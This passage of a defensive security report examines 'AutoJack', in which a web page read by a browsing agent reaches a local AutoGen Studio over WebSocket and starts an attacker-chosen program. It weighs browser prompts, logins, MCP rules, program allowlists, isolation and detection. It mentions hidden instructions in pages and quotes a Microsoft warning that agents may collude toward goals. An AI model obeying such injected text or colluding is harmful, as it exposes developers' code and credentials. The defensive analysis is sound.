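When Chrome (2025) announced the new prompt in June 2025, it listed WebSockets as a known gap. Since version 147, released on 7 April 2026, WebSocket connections to local addresses have also triggered the prompt (Chrome, 2026). In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the engineers explained that local WebSockets were open to many of the attacks that had led to the original restriction. They had postponed the change several times while they discussed it with developers.

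Other browsers were further behind. In March 2026 Microsoft wrote that Edge, which is also based on Chromium, had shown prompts since version 143, but not yet for WebSockets. Microsoft said it planned to add those soon. Chromium recorded no position on the WebSocket change from the teams behind the Firefox and Safari engines. The change doesn't apply to Android WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps. Chrome also does not restrict main-frame navigation, in which the whole tab moves to a local address.

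#### Automated browsers

The prompt also affects headless browsers. The bug report *Handle Chrome's Local Network Access permission prompt*, by sam-yh, describes how the prompt stopped tests in TestCafe, an automated website testing tool, in both normal and headless mode until something dealt with it. With nobody there to click "Allow", the connection doesn't go through, which is the right result for a browsing agent.

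But that report was about Chrome 141, before the restriction covered WebSockets. There seems to be no published test of the newer restriction with MultimodalWebSurfer. sam-yh also asked for a way to handle the prompt automatically, which is reasonable for testing a trusted website. A developer who used the same setting for a browsing agent would remove the protection.

An agent's browser may also be out of date. Playwright normally installs its own copy of Chromium, so a developer can have the latest Chrome on the desktop while the agent uses a much older browser. This is a particular concern for AutoGen, which is in maintenance mode and may be slow to adopt new versions of its dependencies.

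Microsoft's researchers reported AutoJack before the repair of 11 March 2026, at least four weeks before Chrome 147's release. They probably found the attack using a browser that didn't yet restrict WebSockets, but they did not publish its version. If they served the hostile page from the workstation itself, the new prompt would not have applied anyway, because the page would have had a loopback address.

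#### The cost to legitimate sites

Some websites have good reasons to contact a local device or program. Chrome's usage counter put WebSocket connections to local addresses at roughly 0.1%, though an engineer in the Chromium discussion thought sites checking for fraud had probably inflated this figure. *Local network access restrictions for WebSockets in Custom Widget* is a developer's report that a feature stopped working after a Chrome update, with a request for a workaround. The report is also decent evidence that the restriction blocks real connections.

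Companies can allow or block particular sites, or temporarily opt out of the restriction. Chrome Platform Status' *Network / Connectivity* also describes an option, listed for Chrome 154, for sites that need to reach local servers without encryption, though they still need the user's permission.

### Requiring a login on every local service

A working login check would have stopped the hostile page at AutoGen Studio, regardless of its Origin header, because the page had no token to send. Microsoft advises developers to require a login for every sensitive service on localhost, including debugging tools, programs that run code, and development databases.

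For AutoGen Studio, Microsoft recommends an authenticated reverse proxy, a separate program that receives every request and passes on only those from logged-in users. It warns against relying only on a framework's built-in login. AutoGen Studio's login, for example, didn't cover MCP connections.

The proxy doesn't help if AutoGen Studio still accepts direct connections from the same computer, because a web page can then bypass the proxy. The developer would have to put AutoGen Studio somewhere that only the proxy can reach, such as a suitably configured container.

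Microsoft also suggests accepting connections only from localhost and using a firewall to block other machines. These measures help protect against attackers elsewhere on the network, but they don't stop AutoJack, because its connection comes from the same computer.

A login can also fail, as OpenClaw's did. A random token for each session, like the one Anthropic added to MCP Inspector, is safer than a password and adds little work for the user, because the tool's interface can send it automatically.

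The evidence for logins comes mostly from how they work, since nobody seems to have measured how many attacks of this kind they prevent.

### What the MCP specification requires

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 requires Origin checks but only recommends authentication. Under its rules for web connections, servers "must" check the Origin of every incoming connection and refuse any with an invalid one (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). They "should" authenticate all connections, and local servers "should" accept connections only through localhost. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions for a good reason.

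Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes its login system optional. When developers use it, the client must send a token with every request, but never in the web address, and the server must check that the token was issued for that server.

The specification advises against using this system for MCP's local method. Instead, the server takes any credentials it needs from its environment. This is reasonable because the local method doesn't open a network connection for a web page to reach.

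Neither set of rules clearly covers AutoJack. The page reached AutoGen Studio over a WebSocket, which is not a standard Model Context Protocol (MCP) method, and AutoGen Studio then started the program by the local method. MCP requires developers to follow established security practice when they use non-standard methods. That requirement may not apply either, because the WebSocket connected AutoGen Studio's interface to its own server, not an MCP client to an MCP server.

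AutoGen Studio also had an Origin check, which the specification requires for web connections, but it had no login. Someone could follow every "must" in the specification today and still build a similar tool without a login.

Some descriptions of the new version make it sound stricter than it is. A week before its release, Jaiswal (2026) wrote in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the draft required OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access with tokens. The final text requires it only of those who choose to support authorization. Jaiswal also wrote that many early MCP servers "ran locally with no auth at all".

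The Agentic AI Foundation, which published that article, has described other changes in the July version, including a check that helps a client confirm which server sent a login response. These changes make existing logins safer but don't add a login to a tool that has none.

The US National Security Agency had already warned that the protocol could not be relied on for safe defaults. According to the agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, secure behaviour depends on careful implementation, clearer specifications and better testing tools. The July version of the protocol clarified some rules, but developers still have to decide whether a local service needs a login.

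### Permitting only listed programs

A list of permitted programs limits what a service will start, even if an attacker gets past the earlier defences. The calculator would not have been on such a list, so the service would not have started it. Microsoft recommends a list of this kind for any application that starts MCP servers.

The list has to be specific, because many MCP servers are scripts run by a general-purpose program such as Python. A list that permits Python permits almost anything someone can write in it. A safer list would name each approved server and fix its launch options, so that a request could only choose one of the entries as written.

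This takes more work, because somebody has to add each new tool to the list. The effort is small for a company that uses the same five servers every day, but it would be a constant nuisance for people who use AutoGen Studio to try out unfamiliar tools. That may be why the repair doesn't seem to include such a list.

An approved program can also do harm. If the list includes a server that can delete files, an attacker who can start it and send it requests may be able to delete files. Microsoft therefore advises developers to treat any value that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it, including values passed to approved tools.

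The Semantic Kernel fix provides some indirect evidence that lists of permitted operations work better than lists of forbidden ones, but no one has published a test of a program list against AutoJack.

### Isolating the agent

Microsoft recommends running an agent's browser under a different identity from the developer's, using a separate user account, a container or a virtual machine. Some of these would work much better against AutoJack than others.

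Accounts on a computer have separate files and permissions but normally share the same localhost. If the developer moved only the agent to a new account, the agent's browser could still contact AutoGen Studio, which would start the attacker's program under the developer's account. Moving AutoGen Studio to an account with few privileges, as Microsoft also advises, would help more, because the attacker's program would have the same limits.

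A container separates a program's files, and usually its network, from the rest of the computer, while a virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Inside either one, localhost normally means the container or virtual machine itself, so a web page opened there can't use that name to reach a service on the developer's computer. Both can be set to share a network or folders with the main computer, so the developer still has to check the settings.

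For short experiments, Microsoft suggests Windows Sandbox, a temporary copy of Windows that deletes everything when the user closes it. It comes with the Pro, Enterprise and Education editions. Microsoft also recommends Dev Box, a cloud workstation that a company's IT staff manage. Dev Box protects the developer's laptop, but developers who do all their work on Dev Box will probably keep source code and passwords there too.

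Windows Blogs' *Microsoft Execution Containers* describes a newer option, which arrived in October 2026, for containing agents on Windows 11 according to set policies instead of giving them unrestricted access. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* on 9 October that the containers were generally available and that Microsoft planned to let companies manage them centrally "soon". That management applies to agents whose developers have built in support for the containers. AutoGen may never get that support, since Microsoft has stopped adding features to it.

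Isolation makes an agent less convenient because it can't easily open the developer's files, use websites where the developer is already logged in, or work with local tools unless somebody gives it access. Each thing it is given access to is also something else an attacker can reach.

### The same summariser on two machines

Suppose a developer receives a link to an AutoJack page and asks the summarising agent to read it. In the first case, the agent and an affected build of AutoGen Studio both run under the developer's account, as they may well have in Microsoft's test. The page's script connects to AutoGen Studio, which starts a program the attacker chose. That program can read the developer's source code and saved passwords, change files, and perhaps set itself to restart whenever the developer signs in.

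In the second case, the agent runs alone on a virtual machine that can reach the public web but not the developer's computer or the office network. The developer makes the same request, the agent opens the same page, and the browser runs the same script. But localhost now refers to the virtual machine, where no local service is running, so the connection fails. The agent still returns a summary, and the developer may never know about the attempted attack.

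| What the attacker wants | Developer's own account | Isolated virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to AutoGen Studio | Yes | No |
| A program of their choice running | Yes | No, without a separate flaw in the browser |
| The developer's code and passwords | Whatever the account can read | None are stored there |
| Other services on the developer's computer | Yes, if they lack adequate protection | No |
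| The agent's key for using the AI model | Probably | No, without a separate flaw in the browser |
| Influence over the summary | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the same in both columns because isolation doesn't change what the model reads. The attacker can still put false information in the page or hide an instruction in its text. Filters and resistant models help with this, so they are worth combining with isolation.

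If the developer put AutoGen Studio on the virtual machine too, the attack would succeed again. The attacker's program would run there and could take the model key and any projects on the machine, but not the developer's other files. Limiting spending on the key and regularly deleting the virtual machine would reduce the damage further.

Nobody appears to have published this comparison as an experiment. If the developer has blocked the other connections, the result for the isolated machine is fairly reliable because it follows from how localhost works.

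### Detecting an attack after the program starts

Microsoft calls its Defender software a "high-leverage control" against AutoJack because it can detect the last step of the attack. By then the attacker's program is already running, but an early alert may prevent further damage. Microsoft also published searches that security staff can run on their records. If a search finds suspicious activity, Microsoft advises staff to treat the computer as possibly compromised, replace any passwords and tokens stored there, and look for programs set to start automatically.

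The first search looks for AutoGen Studio starting any of 12 programs, mostly command shells, download tools and other Windows utilities. The calculator isn't on the list, so this search would have missed Microsoft's own demonstration. Leaving it out is sensible because real attackers have little reason to start a calculator, but this kind of search depends heavily on guessing which programs an attacker will start. Another search looks for the WebSocket connection, and Microsoft says it works best with a sensor that can detect connections within the computer.

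Much of the June advice is about products that Microsoft sells. The post recommends more than a dozen Microsoft tools and services, including ones for managing identities, scanning code and investigating incidents, but gives no measured results for any of them. It doesn't report how often Prompt Shields catches an attempt to steer an agent, how many false alarms Defender produces, or what happens when AutoJack runs on a protected computer. The researchers already had a working demonstration, so that last test would have been easy to add.

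The products may still be effective, but the post's best-supported advice doesn't require buying any of them. Developers can use free software to add a login, restrict which programs a service starts, and separate the agent from their own files.

### Microsoft's autumn guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft began telling companies to treat agents like insiders, people in an organisation who could misuse their access. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented new features for containing this risk in two commercial Microsoft products, Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, these features grant an agent access for each task and restrict that access if the agent's risk score rises.

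Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions* quotes Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, as saying that frontier models, whoever makes them, "cannot be trusted". Gallot also warned that agents may behave in unintended ways and work together towards their goals "without needing to be compromised".

This is a different concern from AutoJack, in which the agent only opened a page and summarised it, as its user had asked. A risk score based on the agent's behaviour might not change, because the strange behaviour came from a separate program, AutoGen Studio.

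Limiting the agent's access to what each task needs could help more. Summarising a public web page requires a connection to that page and to the AI model, but not to the developer's local services. These limits would stop the script before it reached AutoGen Studio if they covered the browser's own connections as well as the tools the model chooses to use. Limits on the model's choices alone would have the same weakness as a prompt filter.
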